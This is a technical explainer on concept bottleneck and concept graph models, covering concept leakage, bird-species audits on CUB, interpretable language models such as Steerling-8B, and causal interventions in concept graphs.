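The correction sets a concept's score to zero on every training text whose class label differs from the class ChatGPT proposed the concept for. For example, if a Yelp review labelled "negative" praises the food but complains about the price, the correction zeroes the score for "amazing flavors", a positive-class concept, even though the review mentions it. The concept layer therefore learns partly to predict the class, and the 4-to-5-point gap may be a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by predicting through concepts. The concepts still kept much of their meaning. Human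 raters judged how well each concept matched the texts that activated it most, and the average rating was 4.12 out of 5.

Generating text is harder, because a short list of concepts can't determine the next word. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual remedy, which is to add a side channel of unnamed units and train the model to remove concept information from it. Sun and colleagues built such a model on Llama 3 8B. Its only concepts were the datasets' class labels, such as "sports" or "business", so the unnamed units must have supplied most of the wording.

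To measure fluency, Sun and colleagues computed the perplexity of the generated text, which is lower when another language model finds the text more predictable. The concept model's perplexity was higher than the ordinary fine-tuned model's on three of the four datasets (13.0 compared with 6.6 on Yelp) and lower on DBpedia. They regard differences of this size as unimportant, because the perplexity of broken text can reach about 500. Users could control the topic or sentiment by raising one concept's activation, which produced text of the intended kind 76% to 95% of the time, compared with 21% to 69% without the extra training.

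Guide Labs built the largest model of this kind, Steerling-8B, and describes it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It has eight billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. No annotated collection of that size existed, so the team extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into concepts and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text. The concept layer comes just before the step that chooses words, so each word's score is an exact sum of the contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder.

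Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. The comparison doesn't show how much the concepts themselves lower the score, because the extra computing power favours the other models. Steerling-8B also generates text by filling in masked words within a block, while most of the others write one word at a time.

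The team made a better-controlled comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power. Adding the layer changed the exponents of the fitted scaling laws by a small, fixed amount, and the team concludes that the penalty for interpretability doesn't grow with scale. But a fixed change in an exponent can still produce a growing penalty. If an exponent falls by 0.01, the quantity it describes ends up about 7% lower than it would otherwise have been after a thousandfold increase in computing power, and the gap keeps widening after that. Over the range tested, the larger models also relied more on their concepts and less on the remainder.

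## Does the accuracy come from the named concepts?

Often only part of the accuracy comes from the named concepts. Concept scores and embeddings can carry extra information about the label, which is called leakage. This can bring a model close to the accuracy of an opaque network even when its concepts are nearly useless for the task. On the CUB bird dataset, classifiers given the true concepts of each photograph identify the species about 37% of the time, while concept models working from the photograph reach more than 70%. Some of that difference comes from noisy annotations, and there is a serious argument that some leakage is worth having when the concepts are incomplete.

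### How a concept score can carry extra information

In the two-coin example, the annotators label only coin $c$, so a strict bottleneck can't exceed 75% accuracy at telling whether $c$ and $h$ both show heads. Suppose the model instead passes on a soft score for $c$ that is close to 0 when $c = 0$, 0.6 when $c = 1$ and $h = 0$, and 0.9 when both coins show heads. Anyone inspecting the scores would correctly conclude that $c = 1$ in the last two cases, so concept accuracy is 100%. A label predictor that answers 1 only for scores above 0.75 is also right every time, because the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 reveals $h$.

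Joint training rewards encoding extra label information in the concept scores. Using scores of 0.6 and 0.9 instead of 1 adds about 0.22 bits to the average concept loss but removes the 0.5 bits of label loss that are unavoidable with a strict bottleneck. This lowers the total loss for any concept weight $\lambda$ below about 2.25. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 would convey the same information while adding only about 0.01 bits to the concept loss, though the label predictor would have to be more sensitive to small differences in the scores.

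Correcting every score to its true value removes the hidden information. The label predictor then outputs 1 whenever $c = 1$, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

### The early demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, retrained the knee models of Koh and colleagues with one concept at a time. They compared each with an "oracle" that predicted the grade from the true value of the same concept. The oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across concepts, while the joint model's ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. The best one-concept joint model did about as well as the opaque network in the 2020 experiment. Because the grade is a single number, the one unit labeled as a concept can encode a prediction of the grade.

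The sequential models' errors were much closer to the oracle's, according to Margeloiu and colleagues because the label doesn't influence these models' concept predictors. The errors were still lower than the oracle's for nine of the ten concepts, which suggests some leakage in these models too.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that sequential training can leak information even when the concepts are irrelevant to the task. Their task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true concept values were always "no" and would allow only 50% accuracy. A label predictor trained on the concept probabilities reached 69%. These probabilities depend on how far an image lies from each concept's boundary, so they carry information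 about the image's general shape. For instance, a handwritten 9 probably gets a higher "is a 4" score than a 0 does.

In another of their experiments, similar to the two-coin example, the label was whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, and the annotations covered the signs of only two of them. A network given those two true signs was right 75% of the time, the most any model could achieve with them. A joint bottleneck with only two units was right more than 90% of the time.

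Leakage helped less on some tasks. With all ten true knee concepts, the oracle had an error of 0.16, far below the 0.42 of the joint and sequential models with ten concepts. The concepts therefore contain more than enough information to explain the knee models' accuracy. Koh and colleagues' independent model, whose label predictor learned from true annotations, also did about as well as the opaque network. This result is better evidence for concept-based prediction than the joint model's score, which a single concept could nearly reproduce.

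### Why hard concepts don't always end leakage

A hard concept is rounded to 0 or 1, which removes the difference between 0.6 and 0.9. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared soft and hard concepts on CUB. A soft joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ identified the species in 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 concepts right in 0.1%. A hard model identified the species in 79.5% and got all the concepts right in 68.0%.

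Havasi and colleagues then let each concept prediction depend on the concepts already predicted, so the model could learn, for example, that fur and scales don't occur together. This raised the two figures to 81.4% and 81.7%, within about a percentage point of the 82.5% that Koh and colleagues' opaque network had scored with the same backbone. The comparison with the soft models is less direct because the hard models used a small neural network to predict labels, while the soft ones used a linear layer.

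But a hard concept can still leak label information if the model predicts it incorrectly. In the two-coin example, a model could output $c = 0$ whenever $h = 0$. The predicted concept would then equal the label and give 100% task accuracy. Concept accuracy would fall to 75%, which would be easy to notice with one concept but harder if the errors were spread over a hundred. Independent training doesn't reward such errors, because neither half of the model is trained on the other's errors.

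A long list of hard concepts can also identify the class without the model detecting any of them. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough to tell 200 species apart, and CUB models give 112. Mahinpei and colleagues labelled digit images by which side of a random plane they fell on. With 100 of these meaningless concepts, the true yes-or-no values gave 78% accuracy at telling odd digits from even ones, and soft predictions gave 92%. The hard values didn't leak in the strict sense, since they carried only what their labels meant, but high accuracy didn't show that the concepts were sensible.

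*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared hard and soft models on three image datasets with the same ResNet-50 backbone. The ranges below give task accuracy in percent for three models of each type. The soft group includes a concept embedding model.

| Dataset | Hard concepts | Soft concepts or embeddings | Opaque network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73 | 70–74 | 73 |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70 | 80–83 | 89 |
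| PartImageNet | 9–10 | 71–75 | 77 |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given their true values reaches about 12% accuracy. The hard models came close to that limit. The soft models exceeded it by about 60 points while predicting the concepts with 98% or 99% accuracy, so most of their class accuracy must come from information that the named parts don't contain. This is much clearer evidence of leakage than any result on CUB, where the hard and soft models scored about the same.

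### Measuring leakage

The gap between a model's accuracy and that of a classifier given the true concepts is one measure, but it depends on how well each was trained. Researchers also measure the information in the scores directly. *Concept-task leakage*, as *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines it, is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(y; \hat{c}_i) - I(y; c_i)\}}{H(y)},$$

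where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label. In the two-coin example, the true concept reveals 0.31 of the label's 0.81 bits and the leaky score reveals all of them, so the leakage is $(0.81 - 0.31)/0.81 = 0.62$. A second measure, inter-concept leakage, applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. It is the information that two predicted concepts reveal about each other, minus what their true values reveal, divided by the geometric mean of the two predictions' entropies. Negative values count as zero.

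Alshami and colleagues found almost no concept-task leakage in hard models and consistently more in soft ones. But the measure tests each concept separately, so it can miss information carried by several concepts together. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a model that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs. If both scores vary a lot between photographs, neither score alone helps much in telling cats from dogs, but comparing the two does.

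A low leakage score can also mean that the model ignores its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues measured concept-task leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based model, using one training run of each. The energy-based model scored lowest because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage without estimating mutual information. The test shuffles the concept labels between images, so that they carry no information about the image or its class, and retrains the model. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The label-free design from the previous section leaked strongly on this test, as expected from its success with random words.

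None of these methods can show whether a model found the concept in the picture, which is a large part of the problem on CUB.

### How much can CUB's concepts explain?

Saralajew and colleagues tested how well the annotated attributes alone identify a bird by training classifiers on the original annotations of each photograph, using the usual 112 concepts and no image. The best classifier, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time. Decision trees and a linear model did slightly worse, and keeping only the most certain annotations lowered accuracy.

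With species-wide labels, the same 112 concepts are enough to identify the species, but the attributes that an annotator marked in a particular photograph usually aren't. This explains why *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* describes CUB's concept set as complete, while Saralajew and colleagues describe it as incomplete.

The 37.5% is a reference point, and a model that relies on its concepts could exceed it. Some annotators marked attributes of body parts that weren't in view, and the classifiers had only about 24 training photographs per species to help them compensate for these errors. A yes-or-no annotation also leaves out detail that an image model can legitimately use, such as how curved a beak is. A model that scores 50% could well be relying on its concepts, but a score of 75% is reason to check whether the model is using other information.

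The choice of labels also changes what concept accuracy measures. A predictor that reported exactly what the annotators saw would score only about 82% against the species-wide labels, because that is how often the two kinds of label agree. The models in the audit scored 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score this high only by predicting what is typical of the species. Annotators' mistakes account for some of the disagreement, so a perfect observer might do better than 82%. But agreement rises only to 84% for the annotations they were most certain about.

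### Can the concept scores reproduce the model's answers?

Saralajew and colleagues next tested whether two models with ResNet-18 backbones, a joint bottleneck and a concept embedding model, predict the species from the concept scores that a user can inspect. They froze each model and trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict the species from those scores. The *bypass gap* is the model's accuracy minus the probe's. A large gap suggests the model uses information outside its visible scores. They also trained probes on scores rounded to yes or no and on the concept embeddings. All figures are percentages, averaged over three seeds.

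| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on embeddings | Bypass gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck, species-wide | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – | 3.6 |
| Concept embeddings, species-wide | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 7.2 |
| Joint bottleneck, per-image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – | 1.0 |
| Concept embeddings, per-image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 | 15.3 |

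A linear probe on the embedding model's vectors recovers nearly all of the missing accuracy with species-wide labels, and slightly more than all of it with per-image labels. This shows that the missing accuracy comes from information in the vectors, and that a linear probe can match the model when it has access to that information.

The joint bottleneck's label predictor receives only the concept scores, so a bypass cannot explain its gap. Saralajew and colleagues note that the gap may come partly from training the label predictor together with the backbone but training the probe afterwards. If so, gaps of up to about four points may reflect the method, and the embedding model's 7.2-point gap would then be modest evidence of a bypass and its 15.3-point gap strong evidence.

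Hard concepts are no protection here, because the rounded scores can still identify the species. With species-wide labels, rounding barely reduced accuracy, and looking up the species whose row of labels was closest to the embedding model's rounded scores gave the right answer 70.5% of the time. With per-image labels, rounding reduced accuracy by 13 points for the embedding model and 5 for the joint bottleneck, so the exact scores carried more of the information there.

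### How does species information get into the scores?

Even without a bypass, a "curved beak" score may depend on the whole bird. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by limiting how much of the image each score could depend on. A feature in a ResNet-50 can depend on most or all of the photograph, while a feature in a BagNet depends only on a small square patch, and the score for a concept comes from the patch that best matches it. They trained the models on species-wide concept labels and then measured how well a linear probe could predict the species from the scores.

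| Backbone | Patch size in pixels | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| BagNet-33, trained jointly on the label | 33 × 33 | 70.6 | 55.0 |

Going from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. Much of the species information in the ResNet scores therefore seems to come from outside the small region where a person would look for a given attribute. But small patches also hide legitimate evidence, since a wing pattern or body shape may not fit inside one. Saralajew and colleagues add that changing the backbone may alter more than the patch size, and that they didn't test every combination of design choices. They treat the results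 as evidence about how species information enters the scores, not as an exact account of where each point of accuracy comes from.

They also point out that 42.8% is close to the 37.5% that the annotations support. That comparison is rather loose because one figure comes from species-wide labels and the other from per-image labels. When they trained the same BagNet-33 on per-image labels, the probe reached only 25.2%.

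The effect of joint training is easier to interpret because the backbone stays the same. Training BagNet-33 on the species as well as the concepts raised species accuracy by 12 points but lowered concept accuracy by 20, so the concept scores became more useful for identifying the species even though they described the bird less accurately.

Another possible route is the length of the feature vector. A standard concept score is

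$$s_i(x) = \lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert g(x) \rVert \cos\theta_i,$$

where $g(x)$ is the vector of image features, $w_i$ is the concept's weight vector and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. A longer feature vector makes many scores more extreme at once, whatever the bird looks like. In one standard bottleneck, removing both lengths cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% while concept accuracy hardly changed. But the ResNet-50 in the table reached 72.1% using angles alone, with separate features for each concept, so a model doesn't need this route to carry species information.

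### Do the scores respond to the right part of the bird?

If a score for wing colour depends on the wing, hiding the wing should lower it. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that each concept refers to and compared the result with blurring a random area. For the embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, with almost no visible change in the concept scores.

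The BagNet-33 model responded much more. Its scores run from −1 to 1 and fell by 0.437, which was 0.355 more than with a random blur. The two models differ in backbone, image cropping and score scale, so only the comparison with a random blur within each model is meaningful.

A model that depends on a small patch may still depend on the wrong one. With species-wide labels, the BagNet's best-matching patch was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts and 21% of wing concepts. The head is a good clue to the species, and the species determines all these labels, so a model can use the head to predict wing colour. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% for the head, 46% for the body and 39% for the wing. Tails and legs remained below 10%, perhaps because they are small.

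Other tests also show that CUB models often miss the attribute itself. *SUB* (2025) uses synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute differs from what is normal for the species. People identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time. The best concept model scored 45.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing, although the models were up to 96.7% accurate on the ordinary CUB test set. This result would be expected if a model recognised the species and then output that species' usual attributes.

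Alshami and colleagues measured how much of the image evidence for each concept lay inside the annotated part. For CUB, the average was 26–40% with one method of tracing evidence and 53–68% with another. Because these figures depend on the method, they are less reliable than the results of blurring or replacing an attribute.

### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that removing all leakage would make most concept models impractical. Real concept sets usually omit some of the information needed to predict the label, so a strict bottleneck is less accurate. A model can avoid this loss only if the missing information reaches the label predictor some other way. The paper's main claim is that this can happen without degrading the concepts.

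It calls leakage *benign* under two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation has a part $\bar{C}_i$ that a correction changes and a remainder $R_i$ that it leaves alone. The conditions are

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C) \quad \text{and} \quad I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where $R$ is all the remainders together and $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. The first condition, *sufficiency*, is that the remainders hold everything that the image reveals about the label and the concepts don't. The second, *localisation*, is that a concept's own contribution to the label lies in the part that a correction changes.

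In the two-coin example, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 are not benign, because the number that a correction overwrites also encodes $h$. A separate unit for $h$ would be harmless, because someone could correct $c$ without changing $h$, and accuracy would stay at 100%. Even then, the second condition doesn't hold exactly, because $c$ gives 0.5 bits of information about the label when $h$ is known and 0.31 bits when it isn't. The condition is better read as a description of the goal than as a precise test.

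The remedy is the intervention loss from the section on side channels, which is the label error after someone has set every concept to its true value. The paper proves that minimising this loss gives sufficiency. With the true concepts in place, the lowest possible average loss is

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, so the only way to lower the loss is to put more of the missing information into $R$. With the two coins, the first term is 0.5 bits, and a remainder that contains $h$ brings the loss to zero. The proof assumes that corrections leave $R$ unchanged and that the label predictor is flexible enough to use it.

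There is no such proof for localisation. The paper suggests that it occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and taking wing colour from the unit that corrections change is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. As evidence, it describes an opaque network trained without a concept loss. The network's intervention loss was computed after replacing the outputs of 22 units with the true values of 22 bird concepts. Those units came to predict their concepts moderately well, ranking a bird with the attribute above one without it about 81% of the time.

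In the main experiment, the leaky model was about 26 points more accurate than an independent bottleneck, although the two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Tests on other datasets gave similar results, with exceptions that fit the theory. On a nine-concept version of the animal dataset AwA2, joint models that stored the extra information in the concept scores lost accuracy when corrections overwrote it.

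These results are good evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and still respond to corrections. They are weaker evidence that its concepts match their names, because the main experiment gave every bird of a species the same concept labels. A unit called "red wing" could depend on the bird's head and still predict those labels well.

When concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully account for the true label, but its concepts still determine its own prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. So the paper also isn't quite right to argue that such a model can't fully explain its predictions either. A user who needs to know exactly why a model gave an answer may reasonably accept a less accurate model without leakage.

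The papers also disagree about the risks of leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) treats it as a form of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on cues that happen to predict the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* responds only that any deep network can learn shortcuts, although it accepts that leakage may make corrections less reliable when the data change.

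The positions in the defence and the audit are closer than their titles suggest. Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be useful when concepts are incomplete, and they don't want to remove every source of extra accuracy. They ask researchers to find out where the accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

### What does a matching score on CUB mean?

If a concept model matches an opaque network on CUB, its middle layer can carry enough information to tell 200 species apart, and training that layer to predict attributes hasn't made the model less accurate. Not every concept model matches an opaque network, though. The sequential model of 2020 was almost seven points less accurate.

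But a network could get the same score by recognising the species first and then filling in its usual attributes. It would also have nearly perfect concept accuracy and, if its concepts were hard, almost no measurable leakage. So a matching score on CUB with species-wide labels doesn't show whether a network takes this shortcut or identifies the species from features such as a red wing and a curved beak. The shortcut works less well with per-image labels, and probing the concept scores and testing with blurred body parts can help show which method a network uses.

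## How does a concept graph model make a prediction?

A concept graph model predicts concepts from other concepts, following the arrows of a graph, and treats the label as one more variable in that graph. In the Causal Concept Graph Model (Causal CGM) of Dominici and colleagues, the graph determines which predictions can change when someone edits a variable. The graph doesn't have to match cause and effect in the world. It also doesn't fully describe how the model reaches its answers, because each arrow carries a list of numbers computed from the input as well as a yes-or-no value.

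### Two assumptions of a standard bottleneck

A standard concept bottleneck model with concepts $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and label $y$ computes

$$p(y, c \mid x) = p(y \mid c_1, \dots, c_k) \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(c_i \mid x).$$

The product form means that the concepts are independent once the input is known. The factor before it makes every concept a direct input to the label. Dominici and colleagues reject both assumptions as unrealistic. Their example is a model that predicts an insurance premium from smoking and various health conditions. If someone changes "smoker" to "non-smoker", the predicted health conditions stay the same, although smoking affects health. The standard design also requires someone to decide in advance which variables the label depends on directly.

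Giving every concept the same role can also mislead people. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a bottleneck that attributes lung cancer to both "smoker" and "cough". A reader might wrongly conclude that coughing less would reduce the risk of cancer.

Dominici and colleagues call the general problem *causal opacity*. A model is causally opaque if people can't work out how changing one variable would affect the rest of its reasoning. An ordinary image network's only inputs are pixels, and changing one reveals little about whether the network uses gender to decide that a photograph shows a doctor. A concept bottleneck model at least has named variables that people can change.

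### Predicting every variable twice

Let $v_1, \dots, v_k$ be all the variables, including the label. If nobody knows which variables depend on which, the model has to allow arrows in both directions between every pair. This creates loops, because the model may need each of two variables to predict the other. *Causal Concept Embedding Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the model can break the loops by predicting every variable twice. The model first predicts each variable from the input alone, which gives a "copy" of that variable. It then predicts each variable again from the copies of the others.

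The first prediction works as in a concept embedding model, with a presence vector and an absence vector for each variable. Together these two vectors form the latent vector $u_i$. The model computes a probability from them, which is the copy $v'_i$, and then mixes the two vectors, weighted by that probability, to get $e_i$.

Finally, a function $f_i$ makes the second prediction from the mixtures of the other variables:

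$$v_i = f_i\big(\{A_{ij}\,e_j : j \neq i\}\big).$$

The adjacency matrix $A$ has one weight for each possible arrow. If $A_{ij} = 0$, then $v_j$ is not a parent of $v_i$ and has no direct effect on it. The function $f_i$ can be a linear layer applied to the sum of the weighted mixtures, or a module that builds logic rules.

As a probability distribution, the whole model is

$$p(v, v', u \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(u_i \mid x)\; p(v'_i \mid u_i)\; p\big(v_i \mid \text{pa}(v_i), u_i\big),$$

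where $\text{pa}(v_i)$ stands for the copies of $v_i$'s parents. The three factors are the encoder, the first predictions and the second predictions. Every variable may have up to $k-1$ parents, so the computing time for the second predictions grows with the square of the number of variables.

### How the model learns the graph

Dominici and colleagues' smallest test, Checkmark, has four yes-or-no variables. $a$ and $b$ are independent, $c$ is the opposite of $b$, and $d$ is true when $a$ and $c$ are both true. They write that $d$ is true when $a$ and $b$ are, but the rule they extracted from their trained models uses $a$ and $c$. The code for the task in the PyTorch Concepts software library (*Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.toy*) also uses $a$ and $c$.

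To learn a graph, the model starts with a matrix $M$ of adjustable weights. The starting weight of the arrow from $v_j$ to $v_i$ is the conditional entropy

$$M_{ij} = -\sum_{r,s \in \{0,1\}} p(v_i = r, v_j = s)\,\log p(v_i = r \mid v_j = s),$$

which is the uncertainty that remains about $v_i$ when $v_j$ is known. Unlike a correlation, it can differ between the two directions. If $a$ and $b$ are fair coins, knowing $a$ leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about $d$, while knowing $d$ leaves 0.69 bits about $a$. This favours an arrow from $a$ to $d$. Between $b$ and $c$ the remaining uncertainty is zero both ways, so the entropies don't favour either direction.

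The printed formula can't be quite right as a measure of an arrow's strength, because it gives the uninformative arrow from $a$ to $b$ a starting weight of 1 bit and the perfectly informative arrow from $b$ to $c$ a starting weight of 0. The implementation presumably reverses the scale, since the trained models used the arrow from $b$ to $c$.

A threshold $\gamma$ then removes weak arrows:

$$A_{ij} = \begin{cases} M_{ij} & \text{if } M_{ij} \geq \gamma, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

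The threshold starts at 0.1, and training adjusts it along with the weights. To discourage loops, Dominici and colleagues add the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{graph}} = \text{Tr}\left[\left(I + \frac{\beta}{k}\,A \circ A\right)^{k}\right] - k,$$

where $A \circ A$ squares each entry of $A$, $\text{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Multiplying out the power gives a sum of products of squared weights around loops. With two variables and $\beta = 1$, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}A_{12}^2 A_{21}^2$. If both weights are 0.8, this is about 0.2. If one of them is zero, the penalty is zero however large the other is. The penalty therefore doesn't reduce the number of arrows in a graph without loops, so the sparsity has to come mainly from the threshold.

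Training occasionally leaves a loop of weak arrows, so the program deletes the weakest ones until no loop remains. Another approach rules out loops from the start. The graph learner in PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.nn.modules.low.graph.wanda* gives each concept a priority and creates arrows based on differences in priority.

The model can also use a graph from another source. Experts can supply some or all of the arrows, or a causal discovery algorithm can infer them from the annotations. Dominici and colleagues tested both a learned graph and a graph from a discovery algorithm called GRaSP, and kept the GRaSP graph fixed during training. GRaSP was too slow for their CIFAR-10 task.

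### Why training uses the true labels

The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(v' \mid u)\big] + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(v \mid do(v' = v), u)\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{graph}}.$$

The first term is the error of the copies and the second is the error of the second predictions. The expression $do(v' = v)$ means that training replaces every copy with its true label before making the second predictions. Dominici and colleagues set both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 1.

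One reason to use true labels is to reduce leakage, since a label of exactly 0 or 1 can't carry extra information the way a soft score can. True labels also give the second predictor accurate inputs to learn from and prepare it for corrections, since a corrected variable is also 0 or 1.

The true labels also make loops harmless during training. Because every variable is known, the model can predict $c$ from the true $b$ and $b$ from the true $c$ in a single step. The loop penalty pushes the model to drop one of the two arrows, but both predictions are perfect, so neither the second term nor the labels determine which one.

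The disadvantage, as with independent training of a bottleneck, is that the parents are no longer perfect at test time.

Dominici and colleagues' experiments also added a small fourth term that rewards the model for responding strongly when someone switches a variable on or off. With learned graphs, this raised the average effect of a switch from about 7 to 14 percentage points on Checkmark and from 7 to 18 on dSprites, a set of synthetic images of squares and hearts. It did not raise the effect on the CelebA photographs. The strength of the effects therefore depends on a training setting as well as on the data.

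### Unfolding the graph into a chain

During training, the graph has only two layers, with the copies in one and the second predictions in the other. At test time, the model unfolds the graph into a chain. It starts with the roots, which are the variables without parents, and predicts them from their own latent vectors. It uses the roots' mixtures to predict the roots' children, then uses those predictions to form new mixtures, and repeats this until it has predicted every variable. For a variable that isn't a root, the model uses the prediction from the chain instead of the copy.

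Dominici and colleagues justify this step with a theorem. For any variable that is neither a root nor the child of a root,

$$p\big(v_i \mid \text{pa}_{V'}(v_i), u_i\big) = p\big(v_i \mid \text{pa}_{V}(v_i), u_i\big),$$

where $\text{pa}_{V'}$ means the parents' copies and $\text{pa}_{V}$ means the parents' second predictions. The proof is short. By definition, a copy and its second prediction are the same variable, so both sides of the equation look up the same entry in the same table of probabilities. A function trained on the copies can therefore serve as a link in a longer chain. Dominici and colleagues suggest that builders could even train the links $a \to b$ and $b \to c$ separately and join them later.

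But the theorem concerns the function, whose inputs can still change. In a trained network, a copy and the corresponding second prediction are separate outputs and may differ. Dominici and colleagues also trained models with one, two and three unfolding steps on a synthetic benchmark. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.5%, with no consistent benefit from more steps. These results support training with a single step, but they don't measure how often unfolding changes an answer.

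### Working through Checkmark by hand

Suppose that $a$ is true and $b$ is false, so that $c$ and $d$ are both true. The model gives $a$ a probability of 0.9, which is right, but gives $b$ a probability of 0.8, which is wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each arrow carries only a probability. The chain then gives

$$c = 1 - 0.8 = 0.2, \qquad d = 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18,$$

so the model gets $b$, $c$ and $d$ all wrong. If someone corrects $b$ to 0, the model recomputes

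$$c = 1 - 0 = 1, \qquad d = 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9.$$

A single correction has fixed all three variables. The same happens with the rule in the written description, where $b$ is a parent of both $c$ and $d$. The true value of $d$ under that rule is 0, and the model predicts $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ before the correction and 0 after it.

In a standard bottleneck with concepts $a$, $b$ and $c$, correcting $b$ would not change the prediction of $c$, because the model predicts $c$ directly from the input. If the prediction of $c$ was also wrong, someone would have to correct it separately.

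A chain passes on mistakes as well as corrections. Suppose the input contains good evidence about $c$, and the copy of $c$ is 0.7. The two-layer graph would then predict $d = 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$, which is correctly above 0.5. The unfolded graph does not use that copy and predicts 0.18. Both graphs use the same function for $d$, as the theorem requires, but its inputs differ, so the predictions differ.

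### Do-interventions and blocking

Correcting $b$ replaces its predicted value with the true one. A *do-intervention*, written $do(v_j = \kappa)$, sets a variable to any chosen value, true or not, and removes all the arrows leading into it. This can change the variable's descendants but not its ancestors. In Checkmark, $do(c = 0)$ makes $d$ false and leaves $b$ unchanged.

This lets a reader check some properties from the graph alone. If $v_j$ is not an ancestor of $v_i$, no edit to $v_j$ can change the prediction of $v_i$. Dominici and colleagues also use the probability of necessity and sufficiency to measure how strongly one variable affects another. This is the probability that the second variable would be true if someone switched the first one on and false if they switched it off. For $a$ and $d$ in Checkmark it is 0.5, because $a$ decides the value of $d$ only when $c$ is true.

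A user can *block* a variable from influencing the label by fixing all of its children with do-interventions. In Checkmark, fixing $c$ blocks $b$ from affecting $d$. Dominici and colleagues measured how much the predicted label changed on average when they switched a parent variable on and off, both before and after blocking it. The residual effect is the change after blocking as a percentage of the change before blocking. It was 0% for Causal CGM on all four datasets, 98% to 100% for concept bottleneck models and 100% to 106% for concept embedding models.

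The size of the original effect matters too. The table gives the average change in the label before and after blocking, in percentage points.

| Model | Checkmark | dSprites | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 28.4 → 27.8 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 5.6 → 5.5 |
| Concept embedding model | 11.6 → 11.9 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.0 → 1.1 |
| Causal CGM, graph from GRaSP | 21.0 → 0 | 29.0 → 0 | 1.2 → 0 |
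| Causal CGM, learned graph | 16.2 → 0 | 34.1 → 0 | 0.04 → 0 |

On CelebA, the model with a learned graph had almost no effect to remove. On Checkmark and dSprites, blocking removed a substantial one.

As Dominici and colleagues acknowledge, the zeros follow from the design, because editing the parent can't affect the label once the arrows are gone. A standard bottleneck can't pass this test, because every concept has its own connection to the label and fixing one concept leaves the others connected. But its user could get the same zero by deleting the parent concept's weights in the label predictor. The experiment confirms that the architecture works as intended, but it isn't independent evidence that graph models are fairer or easier to control.

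### The model's graph and causes in the world

"Causal" in the model's name refers to cause and effect inside the model. In their slides, Dominici and colleagues describe a model that predicts smoking from lung cancer and heart attack from smoking, although in reality smoking causes lung cancer. It could predict well because lung cancer is good evidence that someone smoked.

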